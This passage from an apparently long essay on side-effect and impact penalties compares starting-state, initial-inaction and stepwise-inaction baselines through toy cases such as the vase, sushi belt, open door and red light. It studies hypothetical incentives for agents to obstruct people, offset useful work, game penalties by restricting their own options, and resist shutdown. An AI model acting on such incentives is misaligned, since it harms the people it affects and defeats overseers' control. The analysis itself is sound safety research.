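where the sum runs over every past course of events τ that ends in s₀. The method looks for the θ that makes this probability largest. To see why a whole vase is informative, suppose that Alice has crossed the room five times, and that somebody indifferent to the vase would have broken it on half of those crossings. The vase would then have survived with probability 1/32, whereas it would almost certainly have survived if she cared about it. A carpet looks the same whether or not she likes walking on it, so its condition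 reveals almost nothing.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with a plain starting-state baseline, which penalizes any difference between the current features and those at the start. In one gridworld, a toy train runs around a track. The agent with the plain penalty immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. The agent that inferred Alice's preferences let it run. The method gave no weight to the train's position, which changes constantly and doesn't help explain the state of the room, but it did learn that Alice would not want the train broken.

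The plain penalty also failed when the starting state was partway through an activity. In a room with apple trees and two apples in a basket, the inferring agent worked out that Alice was harvesting and kept picking, but the agent with the plain penalty did nothing. In another environment, the train needed a new battery to keep running. When the task reward covered only reaching the door, the plain penalty treated replacing the battery as a side effect, so the agent let the train run down.

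The agent with the plain penalty did better when the vase stood somewhere Alice would never have walked. The vase's survival there was no evidence of her wishes, so the inferring agent broke it, while the agent with the plain penalty went round. The inferring agent did avoid the vase if the designers left it uncertain about where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues give air as a larger example of the same problem. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did nothing to put it there, so the method would not infer that they want it. Preserving everything protects such things even if nobody has shown that they care about them.

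### When people keep acting

The argument for protecting the starting state relies on what people did before switch-on. If a tidy kitchen at noon is evidence of what they want, what they do at 12:10 is also evidence, and usually better. Someone who put a sandwich on the table before switch-on did so in order to eat it, so a robot that keeps it there defeats that purpose.

Inferring preferences reduces this problem but may not remove it. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method of Shah and colleagues to interfere wherever the environment keeps changing, because it also refers back to the starting state. The toy train example is only weak evidence against that prediction, because nobody else in that gridworld acts after the robot arrives. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward will probably rate the starting state as the best available. A robot that rated an uneaten sandwich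 this way would have some reason to stop anyone from eating it.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the starting state as a choice, as if the human had picked it from all the states the world could have been in. This makes the status quo look like something people have consented to. But a person who chose something at noon need not be bound by it ten minutes later, and a lodger who has never been allowed to move the furniture did not choose where it stands. Shah and colleagues modeled only one person, Alice. They suggested that later work could represent several people with different goals and separate the conditions they all share from each person's tasks. That would not settle cases where people disagree about the state something should be in, because they share no condition there.

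By 2021, according to Lindner and colleagues, recent work mainly used the two inaction baselines.

### Whoever the world suited at noon

None of these researchers describes the starting state as allocating entitlements, but the earlier case of two people and one sandwich generalizes. This baseline protects whoever benefits from things staying as they were at switch-on. Anyone who later wants to use something up counts as a source of damage, and the robot gains by obstructing them.

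Sometimes the starting-state baseline benefits nobody. The diner wants the sushi and the restaurant presumably wants to serve it, so a robot that keeps the dish from being eaten helps neither of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to others, and that there is no need to avoid a side effect everyone likes, but the starting-state baseline penalizes those side effects too.

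The result also depends on when the robot is switched on. If the designer switches it on at 12:05, the sandwich is in the baseline and the robot has a reason to guard it. By 12:15 the sandwich is gone, so the robot has nothing to guard, even though the two people in the kitchen have the same interests and history in both cases. Whoever controls the switch can exploit this. The person saving the sandwich for supper need only start the robot before the other comes downstairs. Restarting the robot every morning would replace the previous day's entitlements with new ones.

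This allocation is right in some places. If a museum switches on a robot at closing time, the exhibits are where the curators want them, and anyone who moves one overnight is probably a thief. The allocation suits a kitchen at lunchtime less well, because most of the people who move things after switch-on live there and are entitled to move them.

### Rescues and improvements

One advantage of the fixed reference is that it gives the agent no reason to undo a rescue. Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor belt that carries a vase towards an end where it will break, and rewarded the agent for taking the vase off. Every penalty with the starting-state baseline performed well. Because the vase was whole at the start, putting it back after collecting the reward would only add to the agent's penalty. Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent passed a similar test.

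The two belts pose almost the same problem. Each carries an object towards an end that will destroy it, so under this baseline the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt as well as the vase. The designers count removing the vase as a rescue and removing the sushi as interference because a person is waiting for the sushi, but the distance from the starting state doesn't measure that.

The starting-state baseline protects only what existed at switch-on. If the deviation measure penalizes reversible changes, the robot has the same reason to shut the kitchen window after getting its reward as under the initial-inaction baseline. The owner of a rescued vase can rely on the robot to leave it safe, but the robot may shut the window while someone is enjoying the fresh air.

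## The initial inaction baseline: protecting the world as it would be without the agent

The initial inaction baseline is the state the kitchen would be in at each moment if the robot had stood still from the start, so it changes over time. The person would still have eaten the sandwich at 12:10, as she actually does, so the robot is not penalized for the sandwich being gone, though it would be if it had hidden the sandwich from her.

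What other people would have done anyway happens in the kitchen with the agent and in the kitchen without it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues say this is why the baseline does not lead the agent to interfere. In 2026, Marklund and colleagues still described a world where the agent takes no action as a common reference point in work on side effects. But someone has to specify that world, because it never happened.

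### A wire through unstable gas

Armstrong and Levinstein specified it with a piece of hardware. The signal that turns the AI on travels along a wire, and the wire passes through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. Call the event that the signal arrives X. The AI then compares its forecast of the world given X with its forecast given ¬X, the event that the signal failed and the AI stayed off. The simplest of their penalties is

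R = max | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

where V is a list of values for the chosen variables, such as air pressures and share prices, and the maximum runs over all such lists. If the AI thinks some combination of values has a probability of 0.30 with the AI on and 0.32 with it off, and no other combination shows a wider gap, the penalty is 0.02.

An earlier forum post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, described the aim more simply. Someone who did not know whether the AI had been on should still predict the future about as well as someone who did. Another post, *Reduced impact AI*, makes whether the AI is switched on depend on an electron in a wire.

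Because the penalty compares probabilities, it covers only changes that the AI can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly because of that, and Alice beats Bob. They do not want this to count as a high impact, since any number of small things could have swung such a close election. Beforehand, Alice's chances were about the same with the AI on or off, so the penalty does not protect Bob, even though he lost because of the breakfast.

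In the world without the AI, people would still have expected to have one. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the activation signal failed, the engineers would probably try the switch again. They leave this problem to other methods. They also suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody can see whether it is running. The AI could then affect the world only through its decisions, not by merely existing.

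Krakovna and colleagues replaced the baseline in which the machine never receives its signal over the wire with one in which it takes the noop at every step. Neither baseline penalizes a machine for being in the way. Suppose the delivery men left the robot in a narrow doorway before anyone switched it on. If it stays there, it matches the noop world and incurs no penalty, even though people have to climb over it. The wire baseline gives the same result, because a machine that never received its signal would also block the doorway. The robot would be penalized for staying put only if the baseline were a kitchen that never had a robot.

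Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver. If the AI did nothing from that moment, the car would probably crash. The baseline is therefore a crash, and comparing the AI's actions with it gives other people on the road very little protection.

### A definition of interference

The test for interference removes the task reward and asks whether any policy then earns more than the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues introduced it in 2020 together with a new method, which rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. They reasoned that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Each future task i consists of reaching one goal state, and its value from state s is Vᵢ(s) = γᴺ, where N is the number of steps to the goal. Until the current task ends, the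 agent receives at each step

r_aux(s) = β(1 − γ) Σᵢ F(i) Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that task i comes up. With no task reward, a policy π earns

W_π(s₀) = E[ Σ γᵀ r_aux(s_T) ]

where the sum runs over all time steps T. The test compares this total with what the baseline policy, π′, earns.

Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and it matches the kitchen case. The sandwich is either there or eaten. If the robot does nothing, the person eats it. If the robot guards the plate, the sandwich stays, and the robot can still let her eat it later. Suppose one future task needs the sandwich, another needs an empty plate, both are equally likely, and γ is 0.9. The table gives the robot's total in units of β, leaving out the first step, which is the same either way.

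| Auxiliary reward | Do nothing | Guard the plate |
|---|---|---|
| Future tasks alone | 0.45 | 0.855 |
| Future tasks with a reference agent | 0.45 | 0.405 |

In the first row, the robot's best option is to guard because guarding keeps both tasks achievable. It would have no reason to guard only if the empty-plate task were at least ten times as likely as the sandwich task.

The second row includes Krakovna and colleagues' remedy, an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start. Both agents attempt the future task from wherever they are, and the real one collects its reward only when both have reached the goal, so whichever arrives first waits. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the value of the task is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The person has eaten the sandwich in the reference agent's kitchen, so the reference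 agent can't complete the sandwich task, and the robot earns nothing by keeping that task possible in its own kitchen. Guarding the sandwich now only delays the robot by one step on the other task.

Proposition 2 in the same paper generalizes this result. In a deterministic environment, where each action has exactly one outcome, every policy π satisfies

W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀)

In the proof, the value of any task is at most γ raised to n′, because the larger of n and n′ is at least n′ and γ is below 1. An agent that follows the baseline policy receives exactly that amount, because it is always in the same state as the reference agent. The inequality holds for every task at every step, so it holds for the total.

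In deterministic worlds, the method produces the same incentives as discounted RR with truncation, because the RR penalty for each state is γ^n′ minus the value just described, and the agent cannot change γ^n′.

### The default inside the definition

The proof assumes only that the agent can follow π′. If a designer chose "guard every plate" as the baseline policy, Proposition 2 would still hold and guarding would earn the most reward. A robot whose auxiliary reward gave it a reason to let the person eat would then be the one with an interference incentive. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna acknowledged that interference is "defined with respect to the baseline policy".

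The proposition therefore guarantees that the agent has no reason to depart from the default until someone gives it a task. The guarantee is not a reason to prefer one default to another, and Krakovna and colleagues treat that choice as outside the scope of their paper. They intend the baseline policy to represent what happens by default, but don't claim that it is safe. A further question is whether any default is neutral between the people it affects.

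Marklund and colleagues mention Kosoy's 2021 proposal to measure performance against a different default, an agent that always hands the decision to a human. When money depends on the comparison, the parties may want to agree on the default in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme for insuring AI agents in which the contract specifies the noop for each situation. After seeing the price, the operator cannot switch to a noop that makes the agent's effect look smaller than it was.

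### The sushi belt again

In the 2020 version of the sushi experiment, the route through the dish is longer, so an agent has to take a detour to interfere with the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with the future-task reward and counted how often the agents interfered per episode.

| Agent | No baseline policy | Baseline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 0 |
| Approximate | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

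The exact agents computed the value of the future tasks directly, while the approximate ones estimated it with a small neural network. The figures are averages over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 random seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the approximate ones. An agent with no auxiliary reward never interfered.

An agent without a baseline policy will take a longer route to keep the diner from eating. Krakovna and colleagues used the highest β that still let the agent do its task, which gave them the best chance of detecting this incentive. With a low enough β, the agent would presumably have taken the shorter route.

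Adding the baseline policy did not change side effects in the other test environments. For example, the approximate agent broke a vase in its path 0.12 times per episode with or without the policy. This is expected where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, because doing nothing then leaves the world in its starting state.

### A person who might knock over the vase

Proposition 2 applies to the sushi belt, which is deterministic, but not to most kitchens, where chance affects what happens. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that stands still in a room while a person walks in, and 10% of the time the person knocks over a vase. They want the robot not to interfere in those cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90%.

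The method goes wrong when chance works separately in the real room and in the reference agent's room. Suppose a future task needs the vase whole. If the robot does nothing, the vase survives in both rooms with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the robot blocks the person, the vase is certain to survive in the real room and the probability rises to 0.9, so the robot has a reason to block her. If the same chance outcome applies to both rooms, she knocks over the vase in both or in neither. The probability is then 0.9 whatever the robot does, so it no longer has that reason to block her.

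Krakovna and colleagues therefore want to compare the agent with one specific alternative, in which it is settled whether the person would knock over the vase. In a simulation, researchers can do this by reusing the random seed, the number that fixes every chance event. A real kitchen has no such seed, and Krakovna told AXRP she had found no satisfying answer to this problem.

Later work on robots that handle objects comes closer, although it does not concern impact penalties. The model in *WhatIf* (2026) uses the outcome of the robot's real action to infer conditions such as friction and any disturbance, then predicts what another action would have led to under those same conditions. The paper also shows that such predictions can be impossible to learn from averages. Two models can assign the same probability to every outcome of every action, and so fit the data equally well, yet give different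 predictions of what another action would have changed in a particular case.

A robot that turns this visitor away might correctly estimate that she breaks the vase one time in ten and still be unable to determine whether she would have broken it today. Her protection depends on how accurately the robot predicts what she would have done, so people with regular habits are better protected than people without them.

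### Putting the vase back

Proposition 2 concerns an agent with no task, but an agent with a task may earn its reward and then offset what it did. An example is the Vase environment, the second conveyor belt described in the later version of Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 text. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. In the baseline, nobody rescues the vase and it breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation.

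Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step on which the vase differs from the baseline. An agent that rescues the vase and keeps it safe is penalized on 18 steps and scores 50 − 18 = 32. If it puts the vase back after 2 such steps, it scores 50 − 2 = 48. A smaller penalty does not remove the incentive to put the vase back. At 0.1 per step, the agent scores 48.2 for keeping the vase safe and 49.8 for putting it back.

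Krakovna and colleagues found that the agent's behavior with this baseline depended on the deviation measure, including whether the measure discounted distant states.

| Deviation measure | Discounted | Undiscounted |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Puts the vase back | Keeps it safe |
| RR, losses only | Puts the vase back | Keeps it safe |
| RR, losses and gains | Puts the vase back | Puts the vase back |
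| Attainable utility, losses only | Sometimes keeps it safe | Not tested |
| Attainable utility, losses and gains | Puts the vase back | Not tested |

The suspected cause of the mixed result for attainable utility is that the learning process had not settled. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, so the vase's owner would usually have been better off without the penalty.

The discounted measures penalize the rescue because an agent with a whole vase needs a few steps to reach a state where the vase is broken. If it needs three, and γ is 0.99, the reachability of that state is about 0.97, compared with 1 in the inaction baseline, where the vase is already broken. The loss is tiny, but after the agent has collected its reward of 50, no remaining reward offsets the penalty. An undiscounted measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize this delay, because the agent could still break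 the vase at any time.

That solution leaves the person with the sandwich unprotected. A robot that puts her sandwich on a high shelf could still get rid of it at any time, so the same measure doesn't penalize the robot for taking her lunch. The robot gains nothing by taking it either, but if the plate is in its way, it has no reason to leave the plate alone. In Hohfeld's terms, she has a liberty to eat but no claim against obstruction. Counting gains as well as losses would give her something like a claim, but it would also give the robot a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because rescuing a vase and withholding a sandwich both preserve something that would otherwise be gone. This baseline cannot protect both the diner and the vase's owner unless the deviation measure treats sandwiches and vases differently.

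Krakovna has since become less attached to the Vase test. She told AXRP that in its first version the agent kept moving the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly, so she changed the layout so that the agent couldn't reach a returned vase. She took this as a sign that the task reward was badly designed, and rewarding the agent for every step with the vase intact would also stop the offsetting. By 2020 she and her colleagues preferred the initial inaction baseline to the stepwise one, because some offsetting, such as shutting the front door, is desirable.

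### Actions and reactions

People also respond to what an agent does, and the imagined world without the agent doesn't include those responses. Krakovna has pointed out that this baseline protects other people's actions from the agent's interference, but not their reactions to the agent.

Suppose the robot opens the window at 12:20, and someone who notices the fresh air moves a chair over to read beside it. In the imaginary kitchen, the window stays shut and the chair stays at the table. The chair is now a second difference, and the robot is penalized for every minute she sits there. It could reduce its penalty by keeping her away from the chair, or by shutting the window so that she loses interest. If she had been going to read by the window anyway, the chair would be there in both kitchens, and the robot would be penalized for stopping her. The penalty therefore discourages the robot from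 interfering with her choice unless the robot prompted it, in which case the penalty encourages interference.

Armstrong and Levinstein noted that even the news that an AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. The AI would then have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. One of their remedies is to exempt the AI's message from the comparison. A random process sends a message in the world without the AI, and the penalty compares the two worlds on the assumption that the message is the same in both. People can then respond to the message as they like without adding to the AI's penalty. The exemption also covers any harm the message does, which is why they call the arrangement an "unsafe output channel".

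A designer might want to exempt other agents' reactions from the penalty altogether. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) splits the effect of an action into a part that runs through other agents' responses and a part that runs through the environment. In one of its gridworlds, a planner tells another agent which object to pick up. The whole effect of changing the instruction runs through the agents' responses, because the planner cannot move anything itself. If an impact penalty left out that part, the planner would not be penalized for any instruction it gave, and a household robot could avoid the penalty for breaking a vase by asking a child to knock it over.

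### Whose position the baseline protects

The baseline serves people best when their plans have nothing to do with the agent, because they keep the world they would have had without it, including the freedom to use up or rearrange what was there when it was switched on. It is also harder to exploit than the starting state. Someone who wants to save the sandwich for supper gains nothing by switching the robot on early, since the other person would have eaten it without the robot too.

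This baseline favors people the agent harms by giving the agent a continuing reason to repair the harm. If the robot unplugs the fridge at 12:15 to free a socket, the fridge still runs in the baseline, where the robot never acted. A measure that counts the difference therefore penalizes the robot until it plugs the fridge back in. The owner cannot waive this penalty, so the robot has the same reason to switch the fridge back on even when she would rather defrost it. If the food has already spoiled, the penalty for the food continues but gives the robot no reason to act, because the robot cannot reduce it.

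Under this baseline, people whom the agent helps have no entitlement to keep the benefit. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, raised the case of an AI that finds a cure for cancer. The patients live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, all of which differs from the world without the AI. The task reward could in principle cover these consequences, but Krakovna agreed that it would be hard to specify them all. The agent has some reason to undo any that the designer leaves out.

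These positions last only until somebody restarts the agent. If the designer switches the robot off at night and on again in the morning, the new baseline starts from a world where the fridge is already unplugged and the vase already rescued. The robot no longer has any reason to plug in the fridge or put the vase back. On AXRP, Krakovna similarly suggested resetting the baseline when the agent completes its task, though she thought the idea "a bit hacky".

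## The stepwise inaction baseline: protecting the world as the last action found it

The stepwise inaction baseline resets before every action. It compares the real kitchen with an imagined one in which the robot skips only its latest action. Both kitchens include everything the robot did earlier, so those earlier actions don't affect the penalty.

The robot is penalized when it unplugs the fridge at 12:15 to free a socket, because in the baseline it leaves the plug where it is. At 12:16 the baseline also starts with the fridge off, so the robot receives no further penalty however long the fridge stays off. The person with the sandwich is as safe from interference as she was under initial inaction. If the robot does nothing at 12:10, she eats, so hiding her plate would make the world differ from the baseline.

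### Paying once

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for airing the kitchen as soon as it opens the window, and loses 0.1 points a minute for each thing that differs from the baseline. Under initial inaction, if the robot opens the window at 12:20 and leaves it open until 13:00, it loses 4 points and ends with 6. If it shuts the window after a minute, it ends with 9.9. Under the stepwise baseline, the robot loses 0.1 points for opening the window and nothing afterwards, so it ends with 9.9 if it leaves the window open. Shutting the window would be a second change, so the robot would lose another 0.1 points and end with 9.8.

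The agent receives the penalty for an action at the same step as any reward for it, so it decides only once whether the action is worthwhile. The penalty does not recur at later steps, so the agent has no reason to avoid further penalties by putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

Turner and colleagues tested this in 2019 with an ablation study, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. They ran seven agents in five gridworlds. One gridworld tests whether the agent pushes a crate into a corner, and another tests whether it bumps into a pacing human. In the Offset test, the agent earns 1 point for saving a vase from a conveyor belt and loses 2 points from a hidden score if it puts the vase back. The other two are the Interference test with the pallet and a test with an off-switch.

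Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a number between 0 and 1. A learning agent spent 6,000 episodes estimating how well it could pursue these goals, and the planning versions of AUP used its estimates.

| Agent | Baseline | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass |
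| AUP, losses only | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting state | Starting state | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, initial inaction | Initial inaction | Fail | Pass |
| RR | Initial inaction | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | None | Pass | Pass |

The agent with no penalty passes both tests because it has nothing to gain by failing them. But it pushes the crate into the corner and bumps into the human, which none of the other six agents does. Only the three stepwise agents pass all four tests. The fourth and fifth agents differ from the first only in their baseline, so the baseline explains their failures. Turner and colleagues expected RR to pass too with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains, but they did not run that combination. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the stepwise baseline, RR and attainable utility avoided both offsetting and interference.

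These results are clear, but the tests favour the stepwise baseline in one respect. The only effect an agent could undo in the Offset test is one that people want to keep, so a method that never gives an agent a reason to undo anything passes. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), wrote that researchers at the time considered the stepwise baseline the best choice because it avoided both bad incentives. She also described cases where an agent ought to undo what it has done.

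### A vase in mid-air

The first difficulty arises with delayed effects. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, just as it would be if the robot had kept hold of it. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step, because it was already falling. A penalty based only on the vase's present state therefore does not count the breakage at any step.

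Inaction rollouts fill the gap. The agent runs one from the state after its action and one from the baseline state, and the penalty compares the two predictions. Turner and colleagues compared them at a single later moment, which is simple but misses anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues used a weighted average over all later moments. In a deterministic world, the value of state s for goal i becomes

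RVᵢ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vᵢ(Iᵏ(s))

where k counts steps from 0 upwards, Iᵏ(s) is the state k steps after s if the agent does nothing, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose V is 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, and γ is 0.9. If the robot holds on, the average is 1. If it lets go and the vase breaks two steps later, the average is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, so the robot is penalized for a deviation of 0.81 when it lets go. If the fall took 30 steps, the deviation would be 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04. Distant harms therefore incur little penalty unless γ is very close to 1.

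A measure of lost options, such as RR, would sometimes detect the harm to the falling vase without a rollout. If nobody can catch the vase, every state in which it is safe on the balcony is already unreachable, and RR counts that loss at once. The rollout matters most when the agent could still prevent the harm but will not do so by default, as when it sets a vase on a slow conveyor belt.

Lindner and colleagues point out that rollouts assume the agent takes one action and then does nothing, so they leave out whatever the agent plans to do next. A robot that lifts a pan of boiling water to carry it across the kitchen is penalized as though it would stand there holding the pan.

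Lindner and colleagues also expect trouble in worlds where small causes have large effects. In such worlds, an ordinary movement makes the future differ from the baseline in many ways, so the agent incurs a large penalty for doing anything. A designer who lowers β so that the agent will act may also remove the deterrent against serious harm. The problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because a poor forecaster overlooks most of the trivial differences. Lindner and colleagues suggested averaging over disturbances that the agent did not cause and comparing probabilities instead of single predicted futures, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

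### The open door

Even a perfect rollout leaves a gap. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated it in 2020 with a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase indoors unless the robot shuts the door behind it.

Suppose the shopping is worth 10, the broken vase is a deviation with a penalty of 4, and shutting the door takes time and effort worth 1. For simplicity, the penalty applies once to the vase and not to the door itself.

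| Baseline and measure | Leave the door open | Shut the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 |
| Stepwise inaction, losses and gains | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 1 − 4 = 1 |
| Initial inaction | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the robot receives a penalty of 4 when it opens the door because, in the rollout, the wind breaks the vase if the robot does nothing further. Once the robot is outside, the baseline includes the open door and the coming breakage. Shutting the door lowers the robot's score by 1 and does not remove the earlier penalty. If the measure also counts gains as impact, the robot receives another penalty of 4, because an intact vase now differs from what would have happened by default. The initial inaction baseline instead imagines that the robot never left the house and the vase is still intact, so the real robot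 avoids a penalty of 4 by shutting the door.

The stepwise baseline can also keep the robot at home for no good reason. If the vase were worth 12, the robot would score −2 at best if it opened the door and 0 if it stayed in. It could easily prevent the damage by shutting the door behind it, but the penalty counts that damage anyway. Under the initial inaction baseline, the robot would go to the shop, shut the door on the way out and still score 9.

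Lindner and colleagues suggest basing the rollout on what the agent currently plans to do instead of on inaction. This looks promising here, because a robot that plans to shut the door would get no penalty for opening it and would also score 9. But the robot may not follow its plan. Once it is outside, shutting the door would still take 1 off its score and wouldn't reduce any penalty, so a robot that decides afresh at each step will leave without shutting it. A rollout that predicted this correctly would bring back the penalty of 4 for opening the door.

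### The red light

Vika's second example is a car on a straight road. The agent must accelerate to reach the far end, where it earns its reward. After that, the car keeps its speed if the agent does nothing. Further along there is a red light, and a pedestrian is crossing.

When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will run the light and hit the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized for the predicted collision. The penalty is the same whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, so the agent is not penalized for continuing and would probably be penalized for stopping. Under initial inaction, the agent has a reason to brake because the outcome is compared with one in which the car never set off and the pedestrian is unharmed.

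Stuart Armstrong commented that the example showed why a penalty must account for what things mean, since a pedestrian's death is bad and a pigeon taking off from the road is not. Vika disagreed, because she wanted the baseline to give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect and the deviation measure to rank the two effects. A measure of options would penalize the pedestrian's death more, since killing a pedestrian closes off more possibilities than startling a pigeon. I think she is right about this example. Even a measure that weighted the pedestrian's life a thousand times more than the pigeon's flight would give a stepwise agent no reason to brake, because carrying on would not differ from the baseline.

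Another commenter asked why the penalty could not treat defaults that ought to happen differently from those that ought not to. Vika replied that the baseline represents only what happens by default, and that if someone dies while an agent sits unused, the death is not part of the agent's impact. That answer works for initial inaction, where the default is a world in which the agent never acted. But the stepwise default includes a car that the agent set in motion a moment ago, so it is factually wrong to treat the collision as somebody else's doing.

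The same commenter suggested comparing both options with the present moment, in which the pedestrian is alive. Turner liked the idea but thought it would give an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because being shut down is a large departure from the present. He also suggested replacing the noop with a simple trained policy that does what normally happens. If drivers normally brake at red lights, the agent would be penalized for running the light but not for a collision when it sets off. Someone would have to supply that policy, and with it a view of what normally happens.

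### Repair and sabotage

The stepwise baseline removes the reward both for shutting the front door and for putting a rescued vase back on the belt. Shutting the door removes a risk the agent created by opening it as a means to its task, but putting the vase back defeats the task's purpose.

A rule that ignores an action's purpose will fail someone in at least one of these two cases. In the first, a householder rewards a robot for lighting a bonfire of hedge clippings. In the second, a robot lights a candle to find the fuse box, and the candle will soon set fire to a tablecloth. Both fires will permanently destroy something, and each robot could bring the world closer to the state it would be in without its fire by putting the fire out.

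With initial inaction as the baseline, both robots gain by putting out their fires once they have their reward, so the householder is left with the clippings. With the stepwise baseline, neither robot gains by putting out its fire, so the tablecloth burns. Counting only losses does not help, because both fires cause a loss. The designer also needs to know which loss people want.

One option is a task reward that continues for as long as the clippings are burning or burnt, with initial inaction as the baseline for everything else. Krakovna and colleagues thought it reasonable to rely on the designer for this, since the designer only has to specify the task.

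Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of preserving that work. Many tasks have no finished state, and the agent earns its reward bit by bit. An agent that keeps collecting reward after the job is done has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

Vika's alternative is a hybrid of the two inaction baselines, much like the reset she later suggested on AXRP. The imagined agent starts again from the current state each time the real agent earns a reward. The bonfire robot earns its reward when it lights the fire, so a burning heap then becomes the default and the robot has no reason to put the fire out. The candle robot earns nothing until it finds the fuse box. Until then, its penalty is measured against a room where no candle was lit, so it can lower the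 penalty by blowing the candle out.

The hybrid still needs rollouts at each reset and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the candle robot could collect its reward while the candle was burning and receive no penalty for damage to the tablecloth. The hybrid also works only if rewards are rare and mark real completion. If an agent earned a small reward for every step in the right direction, its baseline would reset at each of those steps, and the hybrid would turn back into the stepwise baseline.

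Lindner and colleagues propose using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal but could undo anything else. This works for the front door, since the broken vase does not result from being at the shop. It works less well in the kitchen. If the goal is an open window, fresh air follows from it, but so do rain on the floor and papers blown off the table, and the rule would keep the robot from cleaning up any of them. Because the graph shows only what the task caused, the designer still has to specify which consequences were intended.

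On AXRP, Krakovna agreed with a remark she credited to Rohin Shah, that an impact measure probably cannot be both useful and independent of what people value. Repair and sabotage are an example, since they can be physically identical.

### Changing what it could have done

Armstrong also commented that the stepwise penalty makes an agent time-inconsistent, meaning it would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. Penalties like AUP depend on what the agent could achieve, so the agent can lower them by changing its options, even ones it never meant to take.

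Suppose one auxiliary goal is to reach the pantry, and this goal has a value of 0.9ⁿ when the robot is n steps away. The robot's task takes it from eight steps away to three but doesn't require it to go in. If gains count towards the penalty, each step towards the pantry adds a small penalty, because standing still would have left the robot further away. The five penalties add up to 0.9³ − 0.9⁸, or about 0.30.

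Suppose the robot can first bar itself from the pantry for nine steps, and that doing so takes no time. The earliest it could get in is now nine steps away instead of eight, which incurs a penalty of 0.9⁸ − 0.9⁹, or about 0.04. After that, walking closer doesn't change when it could enter, because it would have to wait anyway. It finishes the task without further penalty, so its total for the same journey is about 0.04 instead of 0.30. If it barred itself by locking the pantry door, nobody else could get in either.

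The argument applies to all three baselines. Under the starting-state and initial-inaction baselines, the imagined robot stays eight steps from the pantry, so the real robot gets a smaller penalty if it can restrict itself so that reaching the pantry would still take about eight steps, even as it walks closer. Restricting itself helps because the deviation measure depends on the agent's best possible future actions, as it does in both AUP and RR. A penalty that only counted broken vases would give the robot no reason to restrict itself this way under any baseline.

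An agent can also change its counterfactual in a way that helps people. Suppose the shopping robot could fit a spring to the front door before leaving, but would lose 2 points for doing so. The door would then shut by itself, so the rollout would predict no breakage, and the robot would score 8 instead of 6. A stepwise robot therefore has a reason to prevent the damage before it opens the door, but not afterwards.

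### A rule without a memory

Computing the stepwise baseline requires only the previous state and the action, whereas computing the initial inaction baseline also requires the time elapsed since the start. Vika counts this as an advantage, because standard learning methods assume that an agent can work out its reward from the current situation without its history. But unless the state includes a record of who did what, the penalty is the same whether the robot or the wind opened the front door.

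This is why the stepwise baseline, after one step, gives the agent's own past actions the deference that was meant for other people's. It gives the robot no reason to stop the person who is about to eat the sandwich, because she will eat it if the robot does nothing. Likewise, it gives the robot no reason to stop the wind from breaking the vase.

Read as an allocation of entitlements, the baseline protects whoever benefits from the way things are now heading.

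| Who is affected | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of a rescued vase | Robot gains by undoing the rescue | Robot gains nothing by undoing it |
| Person enjoying the fresh air | Robot gains by shutting the window | Robot gains nothing by shutting it |
| Owner of food in the unplugged fridge | Robot gains by plugging it back in | Robot gains nothing by plugging it in |
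| Pedestrian ahead of the moving car | Car gains by braking | Car gains nothing by braking |

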